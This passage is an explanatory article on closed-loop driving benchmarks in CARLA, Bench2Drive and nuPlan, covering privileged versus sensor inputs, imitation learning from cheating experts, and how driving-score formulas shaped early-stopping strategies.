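# Closed-loop benchmarks for autonomous driving, and how results differ between perceived and ground-truth inputs

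## What is a closed-loop driving test, and what can the agent see?

A closed-loop driving test puts driving software in control of a simulated car and scores what happens. The software is the agent, and the car it controls is the ego vehicle. The loop is closed because every action changes the situation the agent faces next. If the agent turns the wheel slightly too far, the car moves sideways, the next camera image shows the street from the new position, and a car behind may have to brake.

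Most academic tests of this kind run in simulation. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues argued in *CARLA* (2017) that most research groups cannot train and test driving software on real roads, because even one robotic car takes significant money and labour, and a single car cannot collect nearly enough data. They added that some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage with a real car. Their open-source simulator, CARLA, has become one of the most widely used for testing end-to-end agents, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Two benchmarks built on it are the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking that CARLA's developers run, and Bench2Drive, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in 2024.

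An agent's score in a closed-loop driving test depends on how well it drives and on what information it receives about the street. One agent may have to find the other cars in camera images, while another may read their exact positions from the simulator's memory.

### One simulation step

In an example scene, the ego vehicle travels along an ordinary street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A van is parked on the right, and a pedestrian behind it is about to step into the road. A car approaches in the opposite lane, and the traffic light 40 metres ahead has just turned yellow.

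CARLA runs as a server with one or more clients. The server calculates the physics and renders the images, and the agent runs in a client. The physics includes core details of the car's handling. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass among them. In synchronous mode, the server waits for a signal from the client, called a "tick", before it moves time forward. The example code on the *Foundations* page of CARLA's documentation sets each tick to 0.05 seconds, so the ego vehicle on our street would advance half a metre per tick.

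At the start of each step, the server renders what each camera on the car would capture from its position, and the other sensors produce their readings. The Leaderboard's software then passes this data to the agent by calling the function `run_step`, which must return values for steering, throttle and brake, as CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* explains.

The agent's designers decide what happens inside that function. Many agents contain a planner that produces waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a controller that turns the waypoints into commands. A common choice is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which calculates a correction from the current size, accumulated total and rate of change of the gap between the car's actual and planned motion. On our street, the planner might place the waypoints closer and closer together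 before the traffic light, and the controller would release the throttle and press the brake.

The server applies the commands, moves the car and all other road users, and renders the next images, and then the cycle repeats. Because the server waits for the client, the simulation pauses while the agent computes, unlike real traffic. According to CARLA's *Core concepts*, a module called the Traffic Manager drives every vehicle in autopilot mode. In the original simulator, vehicles and pedestrians could already detect and avoid each other.

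A small event can change the rest of a drive. In an early comparison of two runs with the same random seeds, CARLA's developers saw almost no difference for the first 20 seconds. Then one pedestrian bumped into another, the ego vehicle had to wait longer, and the runs diverged from there.

### Why a small error matters more when the loop is closed

Open-loop evaluation uses a recorded drive instead. The agent receives the recording moment by moment and plans a path each time, and the evaluator measures how far that path lies from the recorded car's path. Nobody carries out the plan, so the next image still comes from wherever the original driver had steered.

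Suppose an agent's plans point one degree too far to the right. At 10 metres per second, a two-second plan ends about 35 centimetres from the correct spot. In an open-loop test this error never grows, because each plan starts from the car's recorded position in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test the car goes where the agent sends it, so if it holds the one-degree error for five seconds it drifts almost 90 centimetres, enough to put the wheels of an ordinary car over the line of a 3.5-metre lane.

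A competent agent would steer back, but one that has learned only from drives down the middle of the lane has no examples of how a street looks from its edge, so its next plan may be worse than the last. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this problem mathematically in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert it copies would meet, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. With an error rate of one in a hundred and a drive of a hundred decisions, isolated errors would add up to one expected mistake, while the bound allows a mistake at every decision. Some problems reach this worst case, though many learners do far better. The error rate measured on the expert's drives can't show whether a given agent faces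 such a problem.

Open-loop matching therefore "cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes", as Guan, Liu and colleagues write in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). It also rewards shortcuts. In roughly three quarters of the validation frames in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real drives, the car only has to continue straight. A network that received the car's own motion but no camera images could come close to the path errors of elaborate camera-based systems on this dataset.

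The first Bench2Drive results, from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, June 2024), are a historical example of open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreeing. UniAD-Base and VAD are end-to-end agents that use six cameras. In the open-loop test, UniAD-Base planned more accurate paths, with an average error of 0.73 metres against VAD's 0.91. In closed loop, its driving score was slightly lower, at 37.72 against 39.42 on a scale to 100 that combines distance completed with penalties for violations. The 1.7-point gap is weak evidence for ranking the two, especially as the paper reports no error bars.

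TCP-traj, another agent in the same comparison, had a path error of 1.70 metres, more than twice that of UniAD-Base, yet it finished 26.82% of the routes without a violation, against 9.54% for UniAD-Base. Choosing the agent with the lower path error would therefore have meant choosing the one that completed far fewer routes. The comparison is not a fair test of the two designs, because TCP-traj had the benefit of training on an expert's internal features. Very large errors were informative. AD-MLP, which used no cameras, had an average error of 3.64 metres and finished no route successfully.

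### What the agent knows about the street

Closing the loop determines what happens after the agent acts, but not what information it acts on, which varies widely across benchmarks and experiments. The table shows five levels of input for the street with the parked van. A bird's-eye view (BEV) is a top-down map of the scene around the ego vehicle, and LiDAR is a scanner that measures distances with laser light.

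| Input | What the agent receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensors | Camera images, LiDAR points and radar echoes; the van blocks the view of the pedestrian | Where the lanes run, what the objects are, how fast they move, what colour the light is, and how to drive |
| Predicted BEV | A map that a perception network infers from the sensors; the oncoming car may be a metre out of place or absent | How to drive, using a map that may be wrong |
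| Detected objects with a true map | Exact lanes, with boxes for the vehicles and people that a detector found | How to drive, allowing for missed or misplaced objects |
| Ground-truth BEV | A map drawn from the simulator's exact record | How to drive, and how fast others are moving if the map shows only one instant |
| Full simulator state | Exact positions and speeds of all objects, including the hidden pedestrian, and the state of the light | How to drive, and what the others will do next |

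A sensor-based agent must infer the scene from its sensors. A privileged agent reads true positions, speeds, map data or traffic-light states from the simulator. An agent that detects objects with its sensors but is given the true map falls in between.

Privileged access to the simulator's state can give an agent two advantages. The agent gets exact information about what is around it, such as the position of an oncoming car. It can also get information about objects its sensors could not detect, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A ground-truth BEV normally includes these hidden objects unless the researchers filter them out. When a privileged agent brakes in time and a sensor-based one does not, we cannot determine from the score alone which advantage made the difference.

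CARLA supports all of these levels. It exposes the exact location and bounding box of every moving object, and its pseudo-sensors return perfect depth or a perfect label for each pixel. Dosovitskiy and colleagues included the pseudo-sensors so that experimenters could control for the role of perception.

The Leaderboard is much stricter, and no agent may receive the true positions of the traffic. CARLA moved it to version 2.1 in March 2025, and the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define two tracks. On the SENSORS track, an agent may use up to eight cameras, two LiDARs and four radars, plus satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The MAP track adds a high-definition map of the road network, which the agent must convert into a usable form itself. A SENSORS agent can therefore work from raw sensor data or from a BEV it predicts from that data, and a MAP agent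 can place the objects it detects on a true map.

Agents on both tracks get the route as a series of points with commands such as "turn left at the intersection". The points can be hundreds of metres apart, which is too far to steer by. The rules prohibit using any privileged information from the simulator, "including planners or any type of ground truth". Teams that break this rule have their entry rejected and are banned.

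nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded drives in four real cities, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its planners receive a structured description of the scene: tracked boxes for the other road users, the state of the traffic lights and a detailed map. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, produced the boxes with an offline system that could look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which leaves "very limited perception noise". Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, state the consequence for their own nuPlan experiments: no localisation errors, no flaws in the map and no missed objects. The dataset does include 128 hours of sensor recordings, but the simulation does not render new images when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. A high nuPlan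 score is evidence about planning, and says nothing about whether the car would have detected the pedestrian.

nuPlan also shows that a closed loop can be closed to different degrees. In its non-reactive mode the ego vehicle moves freely while all other traffic repeats the recording, so a car behind may run into an ego vehicle that slowed down. In the reactive mode the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a distance from the car in front, though pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording.

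Karnchanachari and colleagues also tested an IDM planner, which drives by the same rule. Its score rose from 0.30 out of 1 in open loop to 0.76 in reactive closed loop, while the score of UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, fell from 0.90 to 0.67. They cautioned that sharing a driving rule with the surrounding traffic may have given the IDM planner an unfair advantage. Their caution looks justified, because the scores of rule-based planners fell when *nuPlan-R* (2025) introduced more realistic reactive traffic.

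### Learning from an expert that cheats

The Leaderboard's ban applies only to the agent that drives in the test. Ground truth is widely used in training because of how most of these agents learn.

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce an expert's driving. A computer records each observation with the action the expert took, and the network learns to predict the action from the observation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one of the first CARLA agents this way, on about 14 hours of human driving. Each front-camera image came with a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", because the correct steering for the same image of a junction depends on where the car is going.

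The drift problem recurs here because a good expert seldom strays to the edge of the lane and so seldom shows how to get back. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner drives, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Under the conditions of their analysis, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square. The method needs an expert to say what to do in thousands of odd situations, which is tedious for a human.

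In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a privileged agent on a ground-truth bird's-eye view (BEV) from the simulator, with separate layers for features such as the road, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. This agent, which they say "cheats", then taught a student agent that had only camera images. Both agents produced waypoints, which a PID controller converted into commands.

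Training a cheating teacher first separates two hard problems. A network that learns directly from images and recorded actions has to learn both what is in the picture and how to respond. The teacher only has to learn how to act, because the map already gives the location of everything. The student, which drives without the map once trained, can then focus on learning to see, while the teacher supplies an action for any situation the student reaches, including those caused by the student's own mistakes.

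Chen and colleagues reported that their student was the first agent to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. Those tasks were lenient by later standards, because the car only had to reach its destination in time and could ignore traffic lights and speed limits. The teaching method was still in use in the first Bench2Drive comparison, where three of the agents, TCP, ThinkTwice and DriveAdapter, learned from features of a privileged expert.

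A weakness of this method is that the expert can react to things the student cannot see. In the parked van example, a privileged expert knows about the hidden pedestrian and brakes early. The student's training data then pairs an image of a van and an empty road with an instruction to brake, with no visible reason for it. The student may learn to ignore such examples, or to brake for parked vans in general. Guan and colleagues observe that an expert that drives perfectly with full knowledge can be a poor teacher for an agent with limited sensors, and that a more cautious expert, restricted to what the student could detect, may teach it more.

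## How is a CARLA driving score calculated?

The Leaderboard scores every agent by the same rule, whatever inputs it receives. The driving score for each route is R × P, with a maximum of 100. Route completion, R, is the percentage of the route's length that the agent drove. The infraction penalty, P, starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the agent commits infractions, such as hitting another car or running a red light. The agent's overall driving score is the average over all routes.

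Leaderboard versions 1.0 and 2.0 calculate P by multiplying penalties, while version 2.1, in use since March 2025, adds them up and divides. On a long route with many collisions, this change can raise the score for the same drive more than fiftyfold.

### The two formulas

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* assign each type of infraction a factor p below 1. The penalty is the product of these factors, with one factor for every infraction the agent committed:

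P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

An agent that hits two vehicles therefore gets the vehicle factor twice. In version 2.1, CARLA gives each type a coefficient c instead, and the coefficients of all the infractions go into a sum:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one such infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
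| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly, at each check | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

An agent that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6 under 2.0 and 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1 under 2.1.

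A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount in both versions. The largest difference is for a collision with a static object, which leaves 65 points on a completed route under 2.0 and 62.5 under 2.1. The scores differ more when a route has many infractions. Under 2.0, each vehicle collision removes 40% of the remaining score, so ten of them leave a factor of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Under 2.1, ten vehicle collisions add 7 to the denominator and leave a factor of 1/8, or 0.125, because each collision removes a smaller share of the remaining score, from 41% for the first to about 9% for the tenth.

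The new formula can also reverse a ranking. If two agents complete a route, but one hits two vehicles and the other runs three red lights, the first scores higher under 2.0 (36.0 to 34.3) and the second scores higher under 2.1 (45.5 to 41.7). CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions. A published average can't be converted from one to the other, because recalculating the score requires the list of infractions for each route.

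The term "driving score" can mean different things in recent papers, depending on which version of the formula they use. Many researchers still multiply penalties. *BLUE* (2026) does so on Bench2Drive and on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of one to two kilometres. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) also multiplies them, with the 2.0 weights, whereas *Safety2Drive* (2025) adopted the 2.1 formula.

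CARLA's own sample output can't be used to check the arithmetic, because its penalty doesn't match the infractions it lists. The agent ran a red light and then strayed from the route, with a completion of 25.4, a penalty of 0.8 and a score of 20.32. But 0.8 is the penalty for running a stop sign. One red light should leave a penalty of 0.70 under 2.0 or 0.71 under 2.1, which would make the score 17.8 or 18.1.

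### Off-road driving, slow driving and blocked roads

CARLA's penalty for off-road driving is meant to cancel any route completion the agent gained off the road, so it has no fixed coefficient. If an agent covers 60% of a route and 10 of those percentage points were off the road, it should score 50.

Papers describe this rule in two ways. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024) leaves the off-road distance out of route completion, and *SimLingo* (2025) also describes a cut in completion. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* includes the rule in the penalty, as a factor of 1 minus the share driven outside the lane. The two descriptions give the same score only if that share is of the distance the agent drove. In the example, the share would then be 10/60, which reduces 60 to 50. As a share of the whole route, it would be 10/100, which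 reduces 60 to 54.

The minimum-speed rule compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. An agent that drove too slowly in all four quarters could keep only 24% of its score under 2.0 and 38% under 2.1. Version 1.0 had no such rule, so most agents drove very slowly, according to *SimLingo*, because low speed makes it much easier to react to other road users. Zimmerlin's privileged expert avoided the penalty while aiming for only 72% of the speed limit on free roads.

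Some scenarios can block the ego vehicle indefinitely. After four minutes, the Leaderboard releases the vehicle to continue and applies the scenario-timeout penalty. But the route ends if the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, so an agent that stands still from the start of the scenario would reach that limit a minute before its release.

Four other events end a route:

- The agent strays more than 30 metres from the route.
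- The simulator and the agent fail to communicate for 60 seconds.
- The route takes too long to finish.
- The agent's code produces an error.

These events have no coefficient of their own, but they end the route early, so an agent that strays from it after a quarter of the distance can score at most 25. If the Leaderboard's software fails, the Leaderboard marks the route as crashed and can run it again.

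Collisions can lower both factors in the score. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos et al., 2026) notes that a collision carries one of the heaviest penalties and often leaves the agent stuck. Under Leaderboard 2.0, an agent that hits a car halfway along a route and never moves again scores 30, but one that recovers and finishes the route scores 60.

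### Why the average score is not the product of the averages

Papers usually report the average completion and the average penalty next to the driving score, but the product of these two averages generally doesn't equal the driving score. Suppose an agent finishes one route with a penalty of 0.2 and drives 20% of a second route without an infraction. It scores 20 on each, so its driving score is 20. Its average completion is 60 and its average penalty is 0.6, and their product is 36.

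The driving score differs from the product of average completion and average penalty by the covariance of the two across routes. The covariance is negative when the agent has its worst penalties on the routes where it drives furthest, which is common because a longer drive offers more chances to commit infractions. The effect can be large. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a Leaderboard 2.0 entry from CARLA that used privileged information and had an average completion of 15.20 and an average penalty of 0.10. The product is about 1.5, but the entry's driving score was 0.25.

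### Why stopping early raised the score

Under version 2.0, an agent that collided often could score higher by stopping than by continuing to drive. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) explained why and worked out how far such an agent should drive to get the highest score.

They assumed that an agent commits infractions at a steady rate. Let I be the factor by which its penalty shrinks per kilometre, which they call the infraction coefficient. After d kilometres of a route L kilometres long, the agent has completed 100 × d/L percent and its penalty is Iᵈ, so its driving score is

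DS = 100 × (d/L) × Iᵈ

If an agent hits one vehicle per kilometre, its penalty I is 0.6 after the first kilometre. The second kilometre doubles its completion and multiplies the penalty by 0.6, so the score rises by a factor of 1.2. The third multiplies completion by only 1.5 and the penalty again by 0.6, so the score falls by a tenth. Each further kilometre adds proportionally less distance, but its collision still reduces the score by 40%.

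Setting the derivative of DS to zero gives the best stopping distance:

d = −1 / ln I

For I = 0.6, this distance is 1.96 kilometres. The formula does not include route length, so this agent should stop after about two kilometres whether the route is 5 kilometres long or 50.

CARLA's 20 official validation routes average 12.39 kilometres. On a route of that length, the agent in the example scores about 0.2 if it drives to the end and about 5.8 if it stops near two kilometres. Stopping there would also avoid the minimum-speed rule, because the agent would not have completed the first quarter of the route.

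The steady rate is a simplification, as Zimmerlin acknowledges in his thesis, because infractions are discrete events and some stretches of road are harder than others. If collisions came at random but still averaged one per kilometre (a Poisson process), the best stopping distance would be 2.5 kilometres. The expected score would be about 7.4 for stopping there and 0.7 for finishing the route, so the advantage of stopping early would fall from about thirtyfold to about tenfold.

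Stopping early helps whenever the best stopping distance is shorter than the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated that, on the official test routes, which average 10.295 kilometres, this is true for any agent with I below 0.907. An I of 0.907 corresponds to about one vehicle collision every five kilometres. Agents collided far more often than that. Koran and colleagues recorded 1.63 vehicle collisions per kilometre on the validation routes for TransFuser++, a widely used agent that drives with a camera and LiDAR.

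The multiplied penalty dates from a time when routes were shorter. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* uses the same product, with the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs. Test routes in version 1.0 were only one to two kilometres long, so even an agent that hit a vehicle every kilometre had no reason to stop before the end. By 2023 the best scores had reached nearly 80. Version 2.0 kept the formula but made the routes several times longer, with around 100 scenarios on each training or validation route. An agent that hit one vehicle in each of five scenarios and handled the other 95 perfectly would keep less than 8% of its score.

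#### How teams chose where to stop

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated an I of 0.43 for their own version of TransFuser++, which gave a best stopping distance of 1.18 kilometres. They chose 1.5 kilometres because early results suggested that the secret test town had fewer scenarios per kilometre than the validation town. The agent used speedometer readings to calculate how far it had driven, since satellite positioning was too noisy, and set its target speed to zero when it reached that distance. The simulator ended the route 180 seconds later.

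Renz and colleagues report that they also made their agent stop early. The agent, CarLLaVA, used only cameras and won the sensor track of the 2024 CARLA challenge. It waited until the steering was nearly straight before parking, because other vehicles might have crashed into it in the middle of a junction. The team submitted versions with different stopping distances to the Leaderboard, which scored 3.93 at 1,300 metres, 4.49 at 1,800, 6.87 at 2,100 and 6.35 at 2,400.

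The apparent peak at 2,100 metres is probably noise. When Renz and colleagues submitted each of the last two versions three times, the averages were 5.87 and 5.8, with standard deviations above 0.8. The gain over stopping at 1,300 metres looks more substantial, but that version has only one score.

Zimmerlin and colleagues ran the same TransFuser++ network on the validation routes twice, once to the end and once stopping after a kilometre. Stopping early reduced its average route completion from 68.53% to 11.47% but raised its driving score from 0.96 to 5.10.

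They also noted that no good entry on the test server had completed more than about 18% of the distance, and inferred that all of these teams were stopping early, "either explicitly or implicitly". CarLLaVA's report confirms this for one of them. The inference is less certain for the others, because an agent that keeps crashing and getting stuck will also complete little of the distance.

### What version 2.1 changed

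CARLA changed the formula because of this strategy. It wrote in its announcement that early stopping went "against the spirit of the leaderboard", since teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their agents. The routes and scenarios stayed the same.

With one vehicle collision per kilometre, the score under 2.1 is

DS = 100 × (d/L) / (1 + 0.7d)

This score rises with every kilometre driven, because the distance in the numerator always grows by a larger proportion than the denominator. On the 12.39-kilometre route, the agent scores 6.7 if it stops after two kilometres and 10.3 if it drives to the end.

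Only the sum in the new score's denominator is linear, though CARLA describes the change as one from an exponential score to a linear one. The score itself flattens out as the agent drives on. Finishing the route no longer lowers the score, but in this example the second half, more than six kilometres of driving, adds only one point. Renz and colleagues found about that much variation between submissions of an identical agent under 2.0.

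The new formula can still reward an agent for stopping early. If an agent has driven 90% of a route without an infraction and parks, it keeps 90 points. If it drives on, it gets 100 for finishing cleanly but 58.8 if it finishes with one vehicle collision. Parking therefore gives the higher expected score if the chance of that collision is above 24%, almost the same threshold as the 25% under 2.0. The change addresses the accumulation of many infractions, but not a single infraction that the agent can foresee. This loophole is much narrower than the old one, because an agent on a secret route has little basis for estimating what it will meet on the last stretch.

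### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy a few months earlier. Their normalised driving score multiplies route completion by the infraction coefficient I, the average penalty factor per kilometre, in place of the penalty for the whole drive. If P is the penalty under 2.0 and d the distance driven, then

normalised DS = R × P^(1/d)

If infractions occur at a steady rate, I stays constant, so the score rises in proportion to the distance. The table compares the three scores for the agent that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 12.39-kilometre route.

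| Score | Stops after 2 km | Stops halfway | Drives to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Normalised, with the 2.0 factors | 9.7 | 30.0 | 60.0 |

Normalising gives the strongest incentive to finish, but it also gives very high scores to poor driving. An agent that hits 12 cars in 12 kilometres gets 60 points, which is arguably too many. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore multiplied every factor by 0.2 in their own experiments, so that a vehicle collision counted as 0.12 instead of 0.60. On this scale TransFuser++ scored 4.94 when it drove to the end of the validation routes and 2.27 when it stopped early, whereas stopping early scored higher under Leaderboard 2.0.

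A score based on infractions per kilometre penalises a single infraction much more heavily on a short route. With the unscaled factors, one vehicle collision on a completed route reduces the normalised score to 96 if the route is 12.39 kilometres long, but to about 3 if it is 150 metres, the typical length in Bench2Drive. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised score only for the long validation routes and keeps the official one for Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2. *SimLingo* notes that early stopping is not a concern on routes as short as Bench2Drive's.

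The official scores have the opposite weakness, because they count infractions per route regardless of its length. An agent that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 59 on a one-kilometre route and 12.5 on a ten-kilometre route under 2.1. Under 2.0, it scores 60 and 0.6. Driving scores from benchmarks with different route lengths are therefore not comparable, even when the formula and driving quality are the same.

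### What the weights imply about harm

An agent that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route with no other infraction scores 50 in every version of the Leaderboard. This is higher than the 45 given to an agent that drives perfectly for 45% of the route and then stops safely at the roadside.

Any single number that combines progress with harm has to weigh one against the other. CARLA's coefficients set those weights, whether or not anyone believes that hitting a pedestrian is equivalent to losing half a route. Under 2.1, a collision with a pedestrian lowers the score exactly as much as running four stop signs. Under 2.0, it lowers the score slightly less than running two red lights, which leave a factor of 0.49. The new formula also penalizes repeated harm less. On a completed route, a second pedestrian collision removes another 25 points under 2.0 and another 17 under 2.1.

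CARLA orders infractions by severity, but its evaluation criteria don't include a calculation for the coefficients. Each coefficient depends only on the type of event, so a bump against another car at walking pace and a head-on crash both count as one vehicle collision. If the car hits nothing, driving 200 metres off the road lowers the score no more than leaving those 200 metres undriven.

Other researchers have set the weights differently. *LangProp* (2024) explains that the original Longest6 benchmark used a stop-sign factor of 1.0, which removes the penalty. An agent that ran three stop signs on an otherwise clean, completed route would score 100 on that benchmark and 51 on Leaderboard 2.0. A designer who thought that no amount of progress could make up for hitting a person could set the pedestrian factor to zero.

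A human driver has to stop after a crash, but a CARLA agent can sometimes raise its driving score by continuing. *PlanT 2.0* describes a privileged planner that often kept accelerating after a collision and hit more objects, because its training data contained only successful drives and so didn't show what to do after a crash. This sometimes improved its score, since the car could push its way out of the scene and resume the route, and the extra distance raised the score more than the extra collisions lowered it. Waiting for the scenario to time out would have brought a smaller penalty, but the Leaderboard might have declared the vehicle blocked and ended the route.

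## What does Bench2Drive test, and how does it score an agent?

Bench2Drive tests end-to-end agents on 220 routes in CARLA. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario, a staged traffic situation such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a building site blocking the lane. Each of the 44 scenarios has five routes, which differ in town and weather.

Bench2Drive uses the 39 scenarios of Leaderboard 2.0 and adds five more. It also has an official training set, which the Leaderboard lacks. The set contains 13,638 clips with about two million frames, from 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. Like a test route, each clip covers one scenario and about 150 metres. Think2Drive, a privileged agent that learned by trial and error in the simulator (reinforcement learning), drives in every clip. Jia and colleagues chose it because no other expert could solve all 44 scenarios at the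 time.

Bench2Drive includes a shared training set, which is meant to make comparisons fair. Most teams had previously recorded their own data, and the size and mix of the data strongly affect how well an agent drives. A difference between two scores could therefore come from the data as easily as from the agent's design. In the first Bench2Drive comparison, every agent learned from the same 950 clips.

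### Why the routes are short

When Jia and colleagues designed Bench2Drive, agents on Leaderboard 2.0 scored below 10 out of 100, which made them hard to tell apart. Jia and colleagues attributed this to long routes combined with multiplied penalties. In their example, an agent completes 90% of a route three times, running no red lights the first time, one the second and two the third. Its scores are 90, 63 and 44.1, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

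The arithmetic in this example is the same for a route of any length. Bench2Drive scores are steadier because short routes leave little room for several infractions on one route, and because the final score averages 220 routes. But the scores are also much higher for the same driving. An agent that runs one red light on each of ten Bench2Drive routes, and otherwise drives perfectly, has a driving score of 98.6. If it ran all ten on a single long route, it would score 2.8 on that route.

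Because each route has one scenario, researchers can also see which situations an agent fails in. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) breaks down the results of several families of planners by scenario. Most of them struggled with accidents, construction sites, junctions without traffic lights, parking exits and emergency vehicles, and did better in highway traffic and on plain turns. However, a 150-metre route is too short to test whether an agent copes with a second hazard soon after the first, or drives well for several kilometres.

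### The five measures

Bench2Drive reports a success rate, a driving score, an efficiency, a comfort score and a set of skill scores.

The success rate (SR) is the share of the 220 routes that the agent finishes in time and without an infraction, so each route is worth 0.45 percentage points. Jia and colleagues count every infraction, but according to *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the official criterion ignores infractions of the minimum-speed rule. An agent can therefore succeed on a route while driving far too slowly.

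The driving score (DS) multiplies the penalties, as Leaderboard 2.0 does. If a simulator crash leaves a route without a result, that route counts as zero.

Efficiency compares the ego vehicle's speed with the average speed of nearby vehicles at 20 points along each route. A value of 100% means the agent kept pace with traffic. Higher values are not always better, since VAD had an efficiency of 158% but succeeded on only 15% of the routes. The average excludes any route on which the agent failed to cover the first 5%, so failing to set off does not lower an agent's efficiency.

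The comfort score is the share of short driving segments in which acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within limits taken from human drivers. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that this score mostly measures how long the car stands still.

The skill scores are success rates for groups of scenarios.

| Skill | Scenarios | Examples |
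|---|---|---|
| Merging | 16 | Joining a stream of traffic, leaving a parking space |
| Overtaking | 9 | Passing an accident, a building site or an open car door |
| Emergency brake | 12 | A pedestrian steps out, a parked car pulls into the lane |
| Give way | 2 | Yielding to an emergency vehicle, making room for oncoming traffic |
| Traffic sign | 18 | Turning at a stop sign or a traffic light |

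The scenario counts in the table add up to 57 because 13 of the 44 scenarios count towards two skills. Papers often report the mean of the five skill scores, which gives each skill the same weight however many routes it covers. "Give way" has only ten routes, so the result on one route changes the mean by two points.

This can decide a ranking. In the comparison in *BLUE*, BLUE had a higher success rate than BevAD, a six-camera agent (76.18% to 72.73%), but a lower skill mean (73.89 to 74.68). BLUE's mean was lower only because of "give way", where it scored 50 and BevAD about 77, a difference of two or three routes. Without that skill, BLUE's mean would be more than five points higher than BevAD's.

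### Two protocols with the same name for the score

A Bench2Drive driving score can come from either of two protocols. The CARLA v2 protocol multiplies penalties for slow driving into the score, as Leaderboard 2.0 does, while the Bench2Drive protocol leaves them out and reports speed separately as efficiency. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use these names in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and note that most recent papers follow the Bench2Drive protocol. The agent Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the CARLA v2 protocol and 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol.

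According to the official repository, Jia and colleagues removed the minimum-speed penalty from the driving score on 19 August 2024, two months after the benchmark's release, and raised the run-time limit from 2,000 to 4,000 ticks. At 0.05 seconds per tick, an agent now has 200 simulated seconds per route, enough to finish a route of about 150 metres at half of walking pace. The driving score still multiplies the remaining penalties. The repository's list of changes runs to March 2026 and includes no move to the additive formula of Leaderboard 2.1.

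The first agents had scores under both protocols because Jia and colleagues tested them again after the change.

| Agent | DS with slow-driving penalties | DS without them | Gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 23.63 | 40.70 | 17.1 | 54% |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 22.6 | 69% |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 21.3 | 70% |
| UniAD-Base | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.1 | 129% |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.9 | 158% |

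The three agents that drove more slowly than the traffic around them gained the most, as expected. But the protocol may not account for all of the gains, because Jia and colleagues also fixed bugs between the two tests, including one that gave UniAD and VAD the wrong position for the rear camera.

The retest also reversed the closed-loop order of UniAD-Base and VAD, whose open-loop and closed-loop rankings had differed in June 2024. UniAD-Base has led on driving score and success rate since August, but the text of the paper by Jia and colleagues still describes it as worse than VAD in closed loop. The two rankings still differ for TCP-traj, which has a larger path error than UniAD-Base but a driving score 14 points higher.

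Confusing the protocols can also lead to a wrong explanation of a result. Wang and colleagues attribute the modest driving score of SafeDrive, a cautious agent, partly to penalties of 0.70 for driving too slowly. But its score of 66.77 comes from the Bench2Drive protocol, which doesn't count those penalties. Timeouts, which they also mention, could still have lowered the score.

### What driving score and success rate leave out

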